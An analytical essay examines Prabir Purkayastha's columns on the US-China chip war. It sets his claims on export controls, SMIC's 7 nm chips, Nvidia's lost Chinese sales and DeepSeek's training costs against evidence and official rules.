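# Prabir Purkayastha on the US-China chip war

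## Purkayastha, the chip industry and the US export controls

Prabir Purkayastha, an Indian engineer and journalist, has argued since 2021 that the United States can slow China's progress in advanced computer chips by refusing to sell to China, but cannot stop that progress. He also argues that the refusal will make American companies lose revenue and the US eventually lose its technical lead, and that countries such as India should build up their own technological knowledge. The US is using export controls, which are government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods or technologies abroad or require a licence for it. Purkayastha usually calls them sanctions.

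Purkayastha set out the core of his reasoning in August 2025 in *From Chip Wars to Rare Earth Wars*, a NewsClick column republished by the Indian site The AIDEM. He concedes that the US "clearly holds the upper hand in the chip wars" because it controls the technology of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. But he argues that no state keeps such a monopoly for good, least of all against a continent-sized economy, and he counts the US, China and India as such economies. As evidence, he cites the attempt by the US and its allies to keep nuclear and missile technology from India, which in his view failed. He calls such efforts technology denial. An earlier case was COCOM, the committee through which the US and its allies limited exports to the socialist bloc in the Cold War.

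The column does not say how long the delay will last, which matters a good deal. Its wording would fit either two years or fifteen, but these would mean very different things to the officials who write the controls. Purkayastha seems aware of this, as he ends by quoting Keynes's line that in the long run we are all dead and remarks that the strategic question is who controls the future now.

### His career and the NewsClick case

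Purkayastha, who is on the political left, has worked as an engineer in power, telecommunications and software, fields related to chipmaking. He is a founding member of the Delhi Science Forum, which works on science and technology policy, and in 2009 he launched NewsClick, a Delhi news site with a particular interest in progressive movements. His columns also appear in People's Democracy, the weekly of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), on the left-wing news site Peoples Dispatch, and through the syndication service Globetrotter.

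In August 2023 the New York Times reported on a network of media groups around Neville Roy Singham, an American technology entrepreneur, and wrote that NewsClick had "sprinkled its coverage with Chinese government talking points". Delhi police opened a case twelve days later and arrested Purkayastha under India's anti-terror law on 3 October 2023, according to ThePrint's *How EOW and ED cases against NewsClick and Prabir Purkayastha collapsed* (2026). NewsClick denied the allegations, and Purkayastha calls the prosecutions an attack on press freedom. On 15 May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Prabir Purkayastha versus State (NCT of Delhi)* (Mehta, 2024) that the arrest was invalid because the police had not given him its grounds in writing. It ordered his release on bail without taking a view on the merits of the case. The anti-terror case was still pending in June 2026, with another hearing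 to come.

Two financial cases against him have gone better so far. On 29 May 2026 the Delhi High Court quashed a police case over foreign investment in NewsClick and the money-laundering case that rested on it. Newslaundry's *‘Attack on free press, fishing exercise’* (2026) quoted the judge's finding that a long investigation had found nothing incriminating. The Enforcement Directorate, the federal agency for financial crime, has appealed. The New Indian Express' *SC seeks NewsClick, Purkayastha reply on ED's plea against quashing PMLA case* (2026) reported that on 6 November the Supreme Court gave NewsClick and Purkayastha four weeks to reply. Separately, the Enforcement Directorate (2026) announced foreign-exchange penalties of 1.2 billion rupees on the company and 640 million on Purkayastha himself.

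Readers who believe the propaganda allegation will discount his columns on China, and those who see only persecution may be too generous to them. But most of what he writes about chips concerns machines, companies and dates, which anyone can check without first judging the case.

### How an advanced chip comes about

No country can carry out every stage of chipmaking at the most advanced level. Engineers begin with design software, since nobody can place tens of billions of transistors (microscopic switches) by hand. The programs lay out the circuit, route the wiring, simulate the result and check it against the rules of the factory that will make it. The American firms Synopsys and Cadence dominate this market together with Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but based in the US.

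The design comes from a company such as Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, which owns no chip factory. Nvidia sends the finished layout to a foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs and which Purkayastha calls a "fabricator". TSMC in Taiwan is the most advanced foundry, Samsung in South Korea is a rival, and SMIC is the largest in China. The foundry builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon. It coats the disc with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film, etches the pattern into the material below, adds new material and repeats the process. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of these steps and about three months.

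The projection step, lithography, limits how fine the circuit can be. A standard formula gives the smallest half-distance between repeating lines that one exposure can print:

R = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k₁ stands for the difficulty of the process and cannot physically go below 0.25. If k₁ is 0.3, the best machines of the older type, which use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) and an NA of 1.35, can print features of about 43 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, with light of 13.5 nm and an NA of 0.33, can print features of about 12 nm. A foundry without EUV can still make finer patterns by splitting one layer into several exposures, but each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of defects.

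Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has not let it ship them to China. Purkayastha writes that the US has a hold on ASML because the company's ultraviolet light sources fall under US patents and therefore under US law. He is right that Washington has leverage, but US export rules apply to American goods and to foreign goods made with controlled American technology, not to patents, which are published documents. ASML builds its EUV light sources in San Diego at Cymer, a company it bought in 2013. The distinction matters for his argument because dependence on a supplier lasts until someone else can make the part, while a patent expires on a fixed date.

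Foundries name each manufacturing generation, or node, in nanometres, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. A smaller number means more circuitry in the same area and usually less energy per calculation. The number once matched a dimension on the chip but is now little more than a label. On TSMC's 5 nm node, for example, the gates of neighbouring transistors are about 50 nm apart.

AI needs many of these transistors working at once. Training a model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. To multiply two grids of a thousand rows and a thousand columns, a computer must work out a million results, each the sum of a thousand products and none dependent on another. An ordinary processor has at most a few hundred cores to share the work, while a GPU, a chip that does many calculations at once, has thousands of simpler arithmetic units. The largest models also need thousands of GPUs working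 together, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip. US officials have at different times based their export limits on both.

### The Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

The Entity List, Washington's oldest tool in this dispute, restricts sales to particular customers. Sellers need a licence to supply controlled goods to the foreign companies and institutions on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs the export controls, issues these licences, but in many cases the bureau's default is to refuse.

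Such a list would do little if it covered only goods shipped from the US, since most advanced chips come from Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US controls to goods that a foreign company makes abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, shows how this works. In 2020 its engineers in China designed a phone processor and TSMC made it in Taiwan. The chip needed no American components and could reach a Huawei factory without passing through the US. But under the version of the rule that the Commerce Department adopted that August, TSMC needed an American licence to sell a chip if it was made with American software or equipment and was either sold to Huawei or intended for a Huawei product. The processor was covered because TSMC's production lines depend on American machines and Huawei was the buyer. TSMC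 stopped its shipments to Huawei in mid-September 2020. The US cannot directly enforce the rule in Taiwan, but a foundry that defied it would risk losing its supply of American machines, spare parts and software.

Since October 2022, another version of the rule has applied based on the chip and its destination. An Nvidia GPU made in Taiwan for a data centre in China needs a licence if its performance is above the limit, even if the customer is not on any list. The newest US rule, from November 2026, keeps this version's worldwide reach, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

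### The main US steps since 2019

- May 2019 to August 2020: the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, then twice widened the foreign direct product rule to cut it off from foreign-made chips.
- October 2022: a rule of 7 October restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment, whoever the customer was.
- October 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped link speed as a test and so caught the H800, a GPU with slower links that Nvidia had made for China to comply with the 2022 limits.
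- December 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment and to the fast memory that AI chips need.
- September 2025: the "affiliates rule" applied the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones; the Federal Register (2025) then announced a suspension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026.
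- January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way to licences for Nvidia's H200, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.
- November 2026: a rule in force since 19 November requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and for chips in data centres anywhere that do substantial work for Chinese companies.

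Morrison Foerster's lawyers see a clear long-term trend towards tighter control in this record, "albeit in fits and starts". That seems fair, but the January 2026 step was a loosening, because the H200 is far more powerful than the AI chips that Washington had let through to China since late 2023. The permission came with conditions, published in the Federal Register. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers for use in the US. Production for China may not take up foundry capacity that American customers would otherwise use, and the recipient must screen its own customers to prevent barred parties from accessing the chips remotely.

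The November rule, too, targets remote use. A Chinese company can train a model on GPUs it rents in Malaysia, without any chip crossing the Chinese border. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had reminded exporters that they still needed a licence for chips meant for any company headquartered in China, but it was less clear whether this applied to chips that a Malaysian operator owned and a Chinese tenant used. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reported that the new rule will hurt Chinese firms that train their models this way. President Trump's government issued it on the day he left for a trip during which he was due to meet Xi Jinping.

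The line between small and substantial use is fairly low. Morrison Foerster give it as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit, while leading laboratories train on tens of thousands of chips. The rule adds up data centres that work as a linked whole, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer over several sites. It also covers chips already in place if their owner later assigns them to such a customer. The exemption for the five countries lets an exporter supply a qualifying US-headquartered operator there without this licence, provided it reports the sale. Data centres that already do substantial work for Chinese firms have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain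 a licence or "face future export restrictions".

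## The chip bans of 2021 and 2022

By September 2021 Huawei had fallen from first to seventh place among the world's phone makers, having lost its supply of chips from TSMC. Purkayastha took this as his starting point in NewsClick's *Chip War* (2021). He summed up Washington's thinking as follows: the US is ahead in certain critical technologies, so it only has to keep them from China to stay ahead. He agreed that this would hurt China in the short run, and most of his column explains why he thought it would fail later. (He also gave Huawei's profit for the first half of 2021 as nearly $50 billion, which was in fact its revenue.)

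Phones, computers and AI all depend on chips, but Purkayastha regarded the machines that make chips as more fundamental for a country to master. SMIC had tried to set up a 7 nm production line and needed EUV machines from ASML, at $120 million to $150 million each. It could not get them, so he called ASML's machines China's bottleneck.

Purkayastha argued that the machines depend on knowledge, which he, as a Marxist, takes to be what drives production. In the chip industry, this knowledge is built into design software and lithography machines, and held by the specialists who can improve them. American universities were still its main source, but foreign students, most of them from China, India and other developing countries, did much of the research there, and many stayed afterwards. If the US made Chinese students unwelcome, it would weaken its own supply of knowledge, while China already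 produced more PhDs in science and technology. This argument has some merit, but it applies to visas rather than chip bans, since Washington could stop all chip sales to China and still admit Chinese students.

Purkayastha's argument depends mainly on revenue. China was the biggest market for American chip designs and design software. If those sales stop, firms such as Qualcomm and Nvidia lose revenue, do less research as a result, and eventually lose their lead. He thought the US was especially exposed because it increasingly produces only the knowledge that goes into chips and the machines that make them, rather than the chips and machines themselves. Much of this reasoning came from the American chip industry. Its trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, had told the Commerce Department that the US could keep its lead only by selling to China outside the military sector and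 spending the profits on new technology. Purkayastha remarked drily that the industry also wanted hefty subsidies, but he otherwise accepted the argument its lobby made for being allowed to sell to China.

He relied on the consultancy Analysys Mason for an estimate of how long China would need. ALAI's *Chip war* (2021), another version of the column, cites the firm's May 2021 forecast that China would become self-sufficient in three to four years.

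### Who kept ASML's machines out of China

Purkayastha wrote in 2021 that EUV machines fall under US sanctions because they use software from ASML's American subsidiary. By 2025 he was citing the light-source patents instead. In fact ASML needs a Dutch export licence, because EUV lithography is on the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their controls on goods with military uses. The Dutch approved such a licence for China in 2018, and the US then pressed them to reconsider, according to van der Lugt's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* (2024). Graphien, a pseudonymous writer with decades in the chip industry, writes in *Litho World & Commerce* (2023) that the Dutch gave way in 2019.

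His larger point, that Washington has a say in what a Dutch company sells, still holds after the correction. But in 2022 he also wrote that the Wassenaar Arrangement "has no real teeth", which is odd because the most important machine in his account needs a licence only because it is on the Arrangement's list.

American law may yet work the way he described. In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with America's and would then apply the foreign direct product rule. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine* (2026) explains that the bill would cover older deep ultraviolet machines as well as EUV machines, along with spare parts and servicing for the hundreds of older machines already in China. The Dutch trade minister called the bill "really unfortunate from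 our perspective".

### The "fig leaf" and the American case

Purkayastha responded to the rule of 7 October 2022 within the month, in a column published in two versions. The later version is Globetrotter's *Does the U.S. Chip Ban on China Amount to a Declaration* (2022). He called the rule a gamble and a return to Cold War technology denial, and he did not believe its stated purpose. He wrote that most military equipment uses older chips and that the restrictions hit nearly all of China's leading chip companies. He therefore called the talk of military use a "fig leaf" to fit the ban under the security exceptions of the World Trade Organization (WTO). He was right at least about the legal defence, because when China complained to the WTO in December 2022, the US replied that the organisation was no place to discuss national security.

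American officials gave their reasons openly. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called it a national security imperative to secure "as large a lead as possible" in "force multiplier" technologies like AI (quoted in *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank). Gregory Allen of the same think tank set out the military reasoning in its *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022). China follows a strategy of "military-civil fusion", which is meant to make its best commercial AI available to its armed forces. Allen argued that the US therefore cannot cut off China's military without also cutting off its companies.

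Purkayastha said the industry preferred narrow restrictions to broad ones, but a narrow restriction appears to have failed once already. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. Shell companies bought the chips instead, and the university went on building leading supercomputers with the banned Xeons.

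Allen and Purkayastha both thought the rule would damage civilian industry, and Allen used the harsher language, writing of "strangling with an intent to kill". They disagree about whether the military aim was genuine. Most military equipment may well run on older chips, but that does not settle the question, because a large AI model needs thousands of advanced chips even if a missile needs few. Later events better support Purkayastha's suspicion. If Chinese companies cannot help passing AI on to the army, it is hard to see why Washington has licensed Nvidia's H200 for sale to them since January 2026. By May it had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, though nobody had confirmed a shipment, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Industry Week in Review* (2026).

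He also overstated one clause of the rule. He wrote that no US citizen or resident could work for a company on the sanctioned or unverified lists (the unverified list is for firms whose use of American goods Washington has been unable to check). Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, instead describes a licence requirement for "U.S. persons", including permanent residents and companies, who work with Chinese firms contributing to advanced chip production. The restriction depended on the kind of work, and a licence was at least possible. But for the factories concerned, the result was about as severe as Purkayastha said, because American toolmakers stopped servicing machines that in many cases need maintenance every couple of days.

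### Why start a chip war, and who else pays?

Purkayastha expected "collateral damage" to Taiwan and South Korea, whose biggest trading partner was China, and to Japan and the European Union, whose toolmakers sold a lot to China. He quoted Henry Kissinger's remark that to be America's friend is fatal. Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, thought the US could be harmed too, because foreign toolmakers might remove American parts from their products to escape American rules. After Washington restricted satellite exports, the US share of that market fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent a decade later. Purkayastha cites the Cold War controls, but the satellite restrictions are probably a better precedent for his forecast.

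Purkayastha was puzzled that the US would start a contest it could at best prolong. During the Cold War, the US and its European allies had been the world's biggest manufacturers, and the US had controlled West Asia's oil. Now China was the biggest manufacturer and, by his figure, the largest trading partner of 70 percent of countries. His explanation was the "Thucydides trap", the idea that a dominant power and a rising one usually end up at war, as Sparta and Athens did. He noted that historians dispute this idea, and added that we should count ourselves lucky if this war stays economic. The trap might explain rivalry in general, but not why Washington targeted chips or acted in October 2022.

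He offered a second cause for the timing. In a 2020 report, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) expected China to account for about 40 percent of the industry's growth by 2030, "displacing the United States as the global leader". The earlier version, *Chip War v2* (Purkayastha, 2022), put the figure at 60 percent. The 40 percent figure fits the report's other numbers, but those concern where factories are located. The SIA's *Turning the Tide for Semiconductor Manufacturing in the U.S* (2020) puts China's share of manufacturing at 24 percent in 2030, and BCG expected world capacity to grow by more than half over the decade. CSIS puts China's share in 2021 at 16 percent, including foreign-owned plants. If world capacity grows from 100 units to 150, China's capacity rises from 16 to 36, so China adds 20 of the 50 new units, or 40 percent.

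The US had no lead in chip manufacturing to lose. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, factories in the US accounted for 12 percent of the world's chip manufacturing, while American companies made 48 percent of the world's chip sales. The association was using its report to seek factory subsidies, and a country can overtake the US in manufacturing capacity while remaining far behind it in design.

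Purkayastha ended by declaring the neoliberal world of free trade "officially over". Allen also saw a break with decades of market-driven policy on chips, though he welcomed it.

### Nvidia's missing Chinese customers

If the revenue argument is right, the effect should be visible in Nvidia's results, since the 2022 rule hit that company most directly. In the year to January 2022, the last full one before the ban, Nvidia had revenue of about $27 billion and spent $5.3 billion on research. It billed roughly a quarter of its sales to China and somewhat more to Taiwan, so Purkayastha was wrong to call China the largest destination for every firm he listed. Nvidia has since switched to counting sales by where the customer has its headquarters, as The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) explains. Nvidia's *Segment Information* gives three years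 of sales on the new basis, and the research figures come from *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*.

| Year to late January | Total revenue | Revenue from China | China's share | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $60.9bn | $12.3bn | 20% | $8.7bn |
| 2025 | $130.5bn | $25.0bn | 19% | $12.9bn |
| 2026 | $215.9bn | $19.7bn | 9% | $18.5bn |

At first the controls did not shrink Nvidia's Chinese business, because it sold weaker chips designed to stay under the limits. Then in April 2025 Washington required a licence to export one of these, the H20, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. That November its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that large orders had "never materialized", and she blamed geopolitics and "the increasingly competitive market in China", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). A year later,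 Nvidia's revenue forecast of $130 billion for the current quarter assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Purkayastha was right that Nvidia would lose much of its Chinese market, but the next step in his argument has not proved correct. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, twice that of a year earlier. Its research spending rose to $6.3 billion in the three months to April, from $4.0 billion a year before, according to its quarterly filing.

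The AI boom hides a loss in Nvidia's sales to China. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia's sales outside China grew by 86 percent. If sales to China had grown as fast, they would have reached about $47 billion, $27 billion more than they did. Nvidia spent 8.6 percent of its revenue on research that year, so at the same rate the missing sales would have paid for about $2.3 billion of research, on top of the $18.5 billion it spent. This is a rough upper estimate, since some of the buyers left for Chinese competitors and some of the chips they would have bought went to other customers. Purkayastha wrote that the $52.7 billion the US had set aside for its chip industry could not make up for the lost sales. By this estimate, Nvidia alone may have lost about half that amount in sales in a single year.

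Cash is also a poor guide to how much research Nvidia does. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reported that the company returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the latest quarter. That is more than it spent on research in the whole of the previous fiscal year, so it would be unlikely to hire more engineers because it sold more in China. Sales in China could matter more to its research if demand for AI chips fell. Purkayastha expected the world chip market to double to $1 trillion by 2030, but TSMC expects it to reach that figure this year, and a market that has grown so fast could also shrink.

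ASML's sales to China rose from about 14 percent of its revenue in 2022 to about a third in 2025, all of it from older machines and services. Its total revenue rose from €21.2 billion in 2022 to €28.3 billion in 2024, and its research spending from about €3.3 billion to €4.3 billion. Chinese factories had been stocking up in case the rules tightened, or in Allen's words "buying everything it can from the store before it closes". Some of these sales would otherwise have come in later years, and ASML expects only about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to AIChief. Purkayastha expected ASML to suffer more than any other European company, but so far it has grown, and it has become the most valuable listed company in Europe.

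A stronger form of Purkayastha's argument is that the money Chinese buyers no longer spend on American chips goes to Chinese designers, who can use it to improve. Nvidia's accounts would not show this. Allen raised the same objection in 2022 and said its reasoning would be sound if Washington had banned only chips. He replied, however, that Washington had also blocked the software to design chips, the machines to make them and the parts to build such machines. A Chinese designer might then have customers and money but no factory able to make its best designs.

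Sheehan was less sure. Chip designers, foundries and toolmakers improve by working on problems together, and China's best firms had always preferred foreign partners. The ban would force them to work with each other. He thought that if they survived the first years, they might come out strong and free of American control.

### SMIC's 7 nm chip and the forecast of self-sufficiency

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC (Li, *US-China tech war*, 2023). Purkayastha argued in *The China-US chip wars* (2023) that the release proved again that "technology denial regimes do not work". He recalled that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had warned a few months earlier that China would build what it could not buy. However, he said a claim that Huawei had matched Nvidia's A100 AI chip still needed checking.

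The phone was certainly an achievement, but Huawei had been selling phones with 7 nm chips since 2018, when TSMC made them, as CSIS pointed out. It had needed nearly five years to get back to the same node. SMIC had also made the new chip with foreign machines, and Graphien explains how the rules let it have them. The October 2022 rule restricted lithography machines that could print features of 45 nm or less. To work out what a machine could print, officials used the standard formula (R = k₁ × λ / NA) with k₁ set at 0.35. For the best deep ultraviolet machines this gives

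0.35 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 50 nm

which is above the limit, so the machines escaped it. Lithography engineers can in practice get k₁ down to about 0.27, and then the same machine prints 38 nm.

That is still too coarse for a 7 nm chip, whose finest layers take three or four exposures each. The exposures must line up to within a few nanometres. Factories normally send a wafer through whichever machine is free, which nearly doubles the alignment error. A factory willing to spend extra time and money can return each wafer to the same machine, measure it more often and redo the bad layers.

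Purkayastha knew that SMIC had used ASML's older machines, and wrote that they were "not yet under sanctions". This weakens his conclusion a good deal, because a chip made on machines that China was free to buy is little evidence of what happens when China cannot buy them. China Leadership Monitor drew the opposite lesson from the same phone and called SMIC's success "a direct result of loose licensing". Shrivastava and Jash (2025) are closer to Purkayastha in *China's semiconductor conundrum*, arguing that American policy unintentionally sped up Chinese innovation. Both readings can be true, since loose licences may have given SMIC the machines and the ban may have given it a reason to push them so hard.

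American officials doubted that SMIC could make such chips in quantity, Fortune (2024) reported. But Huawei's next phone, the Pura 70, also used the 7 nm process, according to a second Fortune (2024) report. Purkayastha had written that any chip below 7 nm would need EUV, but The Economist reports that SMIC and Huawei now make such chips by multiple exposure instead, at higher cost and with more errors. He had also asked whether combining several simpler chips could be a workaround, and Chinese firms are now stacking AI chips for this purpose, according to Asia Times.

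The forecast of self-sufficiency by 2024 or 2025 was nonetheless wrong, since China still provided a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. Sheehan guessed in 2022 that the rules would be devastating for one to three years, and that China would begin to find other sources of equipment in four to ten. The first guess looks too gloomy for China after the Mate 60 Pro, but the second has held up better. Nusca (2026), in *A Chinese firm has begun manufacturing chipmaking machines*, reported that a Chinese firm began making its own lithography machines in July 2026. TechCentral.ie identifies the firm as the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group and describes the machine as immersion deep ultraviolet, the most advanced type short of EUV.

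China is further from having EUV, which Purkayastha in 2023 called the "trump card" of the US and its allies. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has raised concerns that one of ASML's machines may have reached China, but he has published no evidence, and ASML says it knows where all 340 are. Former ASML engineers completed a Chinese prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025, but as of last December it had produced no working chips. The Chinese government wants some by 2028, while most industry experts think a fully functional machine could take another ten years. The Dutch refusal of 2019 will have held China back for nine years if the government meets its target, and for about seventeen if the experts are right. Purkayastha ended his 2023 column by writing that cutting off a large economy does not work "forever", which either figure would support. In another version, *Chip War Between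 US, China* (2023), he wrote "not for any length of time", which was already untrue.

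## DeepSeek and whether China can manage with weaker chips

Apart from making better chips, China can try to get more out of weaker ones. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI laboratory that belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before it answers. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, its general model from the month before. A week later Nvidia's shares fell by 17 percent in a day, as investors began to doubt that AI would need so many of its chips. Purkayastha gave his view the next month in *DeepSeek's Deep Shock to the US AI Behemoths* (2025). (He wrote that Nvidia had lost "nearly $600 million" that day. It lost about $593 billion.)

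According to Purkayastha, DeepSeek, a little-known company, had matched the best American models in two months for under $6 million, which he put at 3 to 5 percent of what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta spent. It used the H800, Nvidia's chip for China. He thought DeepSeek had succeeded through "clever engineering" rather than new mathematics, while its rivals had relied on money and computing power.

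### The engineering and its publication

The column does not describe the engineering, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) does. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Large parts of the network consist of separate "experts", and a small routing calculation picks a few of them for each token. V3 therefore needs far less arithmetic per token than a model of the same size that uses all its parameters.

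The experts sit on different GPUs, so data must constantly travel between chips over the H800's links, which are its weak point. DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the work so that the chips process some data while exchanging other data. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones.

Purkayastha calls the H800 "crippled", which is too strong. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), it matched the computing performance of the H100, the chip that Washington had banned. Nor did DeepSeek start from nothing. Its parent, High-Flyer, owned more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, when only four other companies in China had as many, Gregory Allen notes in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. (Purkayastha dates a heavy loss at the founder's funds to 2012, three years before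 High-Flyer existed.)

Purkayastha emphasizes that DeepSeek published its work. Anyone can download both models and run them, and two technical reports explain the methods. He offers this as an answer to readers who are "deeply suspicious of any Chinese claims", and he also values it because others can build on the work. It is a fairly good answer, since CSIS reported that researchers at American universities soon reproduced some of the results. But nobody can tell from a downloaded model how many chips were used to train it or how many experiments failed first.

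### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek counted 2.664 million GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) for V3's main training, 119,000 for teaching it to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the final adjustments. It assumed that an H800 costs $2 an hour to rent:

2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, this comes to about 57 days, so Purkayastha's "two months" is right. But DeepSeek says the cost figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments", in which researchers change or remove one part of a model to see what it contributes. It also excludes salaries, because it counts only the rental price of the chips. And it covers only V3, although Purkayastha argues that the important advances were in reasoning models such as R1.

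For $5.6 million to be 3 to 5 percent of a rival's cost, the rival must have spent between $112 million and $186 million. The column does not say which American model cost that much, or whether the figure would include failed experiments. In *DeepSeek*, his testimony to Congress, Allen (2025) said it was unfair to compare the cost of one successful run with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American firms require. He also said that the $5.6 million omits the final adjustments, but DeepSeek's table includes them. The chip consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers, almost 300 times the $5.6 million. That figure is not a good measure of V3's cost either, because the same servers can train many models.

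Some saving was to be expected. RAND estimates that better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. Allen judged DeepSeek's models of January 2025 to be level with the best American ones of the previous summer, about six months earlier. On that trend alone, DeepSeek would have needed about 60 percent of the computing power used for the American models. Either DeepSeek did far better than the trend or the figure of 3 to 5 percent is too low. The missing research costs suggest that the figure is too low, though they may not explain the whole gap.

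### Nvidia's shares, new entrants and data centres

Purkayastha predicted "a major correction" in Nvidia's share price and thought it was already visible in the drop of January 2025, which cut the company's value from about $3.5 trillion to $2.9 trillion. The shares had mostly recovered by March, and in November 2026 China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) put the company's value at $4.5 trillion. AI shares may still crash, but Nvidia's value has so far risen by more than half since the January drop.

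He also expected many more companies to enter the race, now that they knew entry cost less than the big firms had told them. This prediction is harder to judge. Moonshot AI and Z.ai, two of the Chinese laboratories that have since pressed their American rivals hardest, both existed before the column. Staying near the front has also become more expensive. DeepSeek's V4, previewed in 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3. Alibaba alone made capital investments of $7.6 billion in the quarter to September, 60 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026). However, starting a business that adapts or runs someone else's open-weight model has become cheap, partly because of DeepSeek.

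His forecast about data centres has proved the least accurate. He questioned whether the industry still needed the huge ones it was planning, saying DeepSeek had "deep-sixed the concept that bigger is better". He compared the moment to the arrival of the personal computer, which ended the age of room-sized IBM machines. He reasoned that with less demand for electricity, the US would build fewer gas-fired power stations, reducing the threat of a rapid rise in its emissions.

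Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025. ORF Middle East's *The Geopolitical Implications of the Looming AI Bubble* had put the four companies' plans at $635 billion to $665 billion, so even recent estimates have been too low. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres worldwide will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). How much this adds to American emissions depends on which power stations supply the electricity, but the fall in demand that Purkayastha's forecast relied on has not happened.

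He wrongly assumed that laboratories would keep the savings from greater efficiency. Dario Amodei, who runs the American laboratory Anthropic, explained at the time that companies use efficiency gains to train smarter models, because smarter models are worth so much to them. The personal computer is arguably a precedent, since cheap machines led the world to buy far more computing than before.

### Algorithms, more chips and cheap electricity

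Purkayastha made the case for weaker chips more carefully in *The US-China Trade War* (October 2025), where he asked why China felt strong enough to answer American export controls with its own. He suggested that China saw two ways to make up for its weaker chips: smarter algorithms like DeepSeek's, and larger numbers of less efficient chips, which "can produce the same results, albeit at higher energy costs". China could bear those costs because it has cheap renewable power and a robust grid. He concluded that the contest is over computing and energy together, and no longer just over who makes the best chip.

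His argument can be written as a product:

useful computing = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of time spent calculating × efficiency of the algorithms

China is behind on the speed of individual chips. Purkayastha thinks it can compensate by using more chips and better algorithms, though the extra chips would use more electricity.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 follows this plan. It links 384 of the company's Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 Blackwell GPUs. SemiAnalysis compared the two systems in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (2025). A petaflop here is a thousand trillion calculations a second with 16-bit numbers.

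| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Speed per chip | 0.78 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops |
| Total speed | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
| Electricity use | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Electricity per petaflop | 1.9 kW | 0.8 kW |

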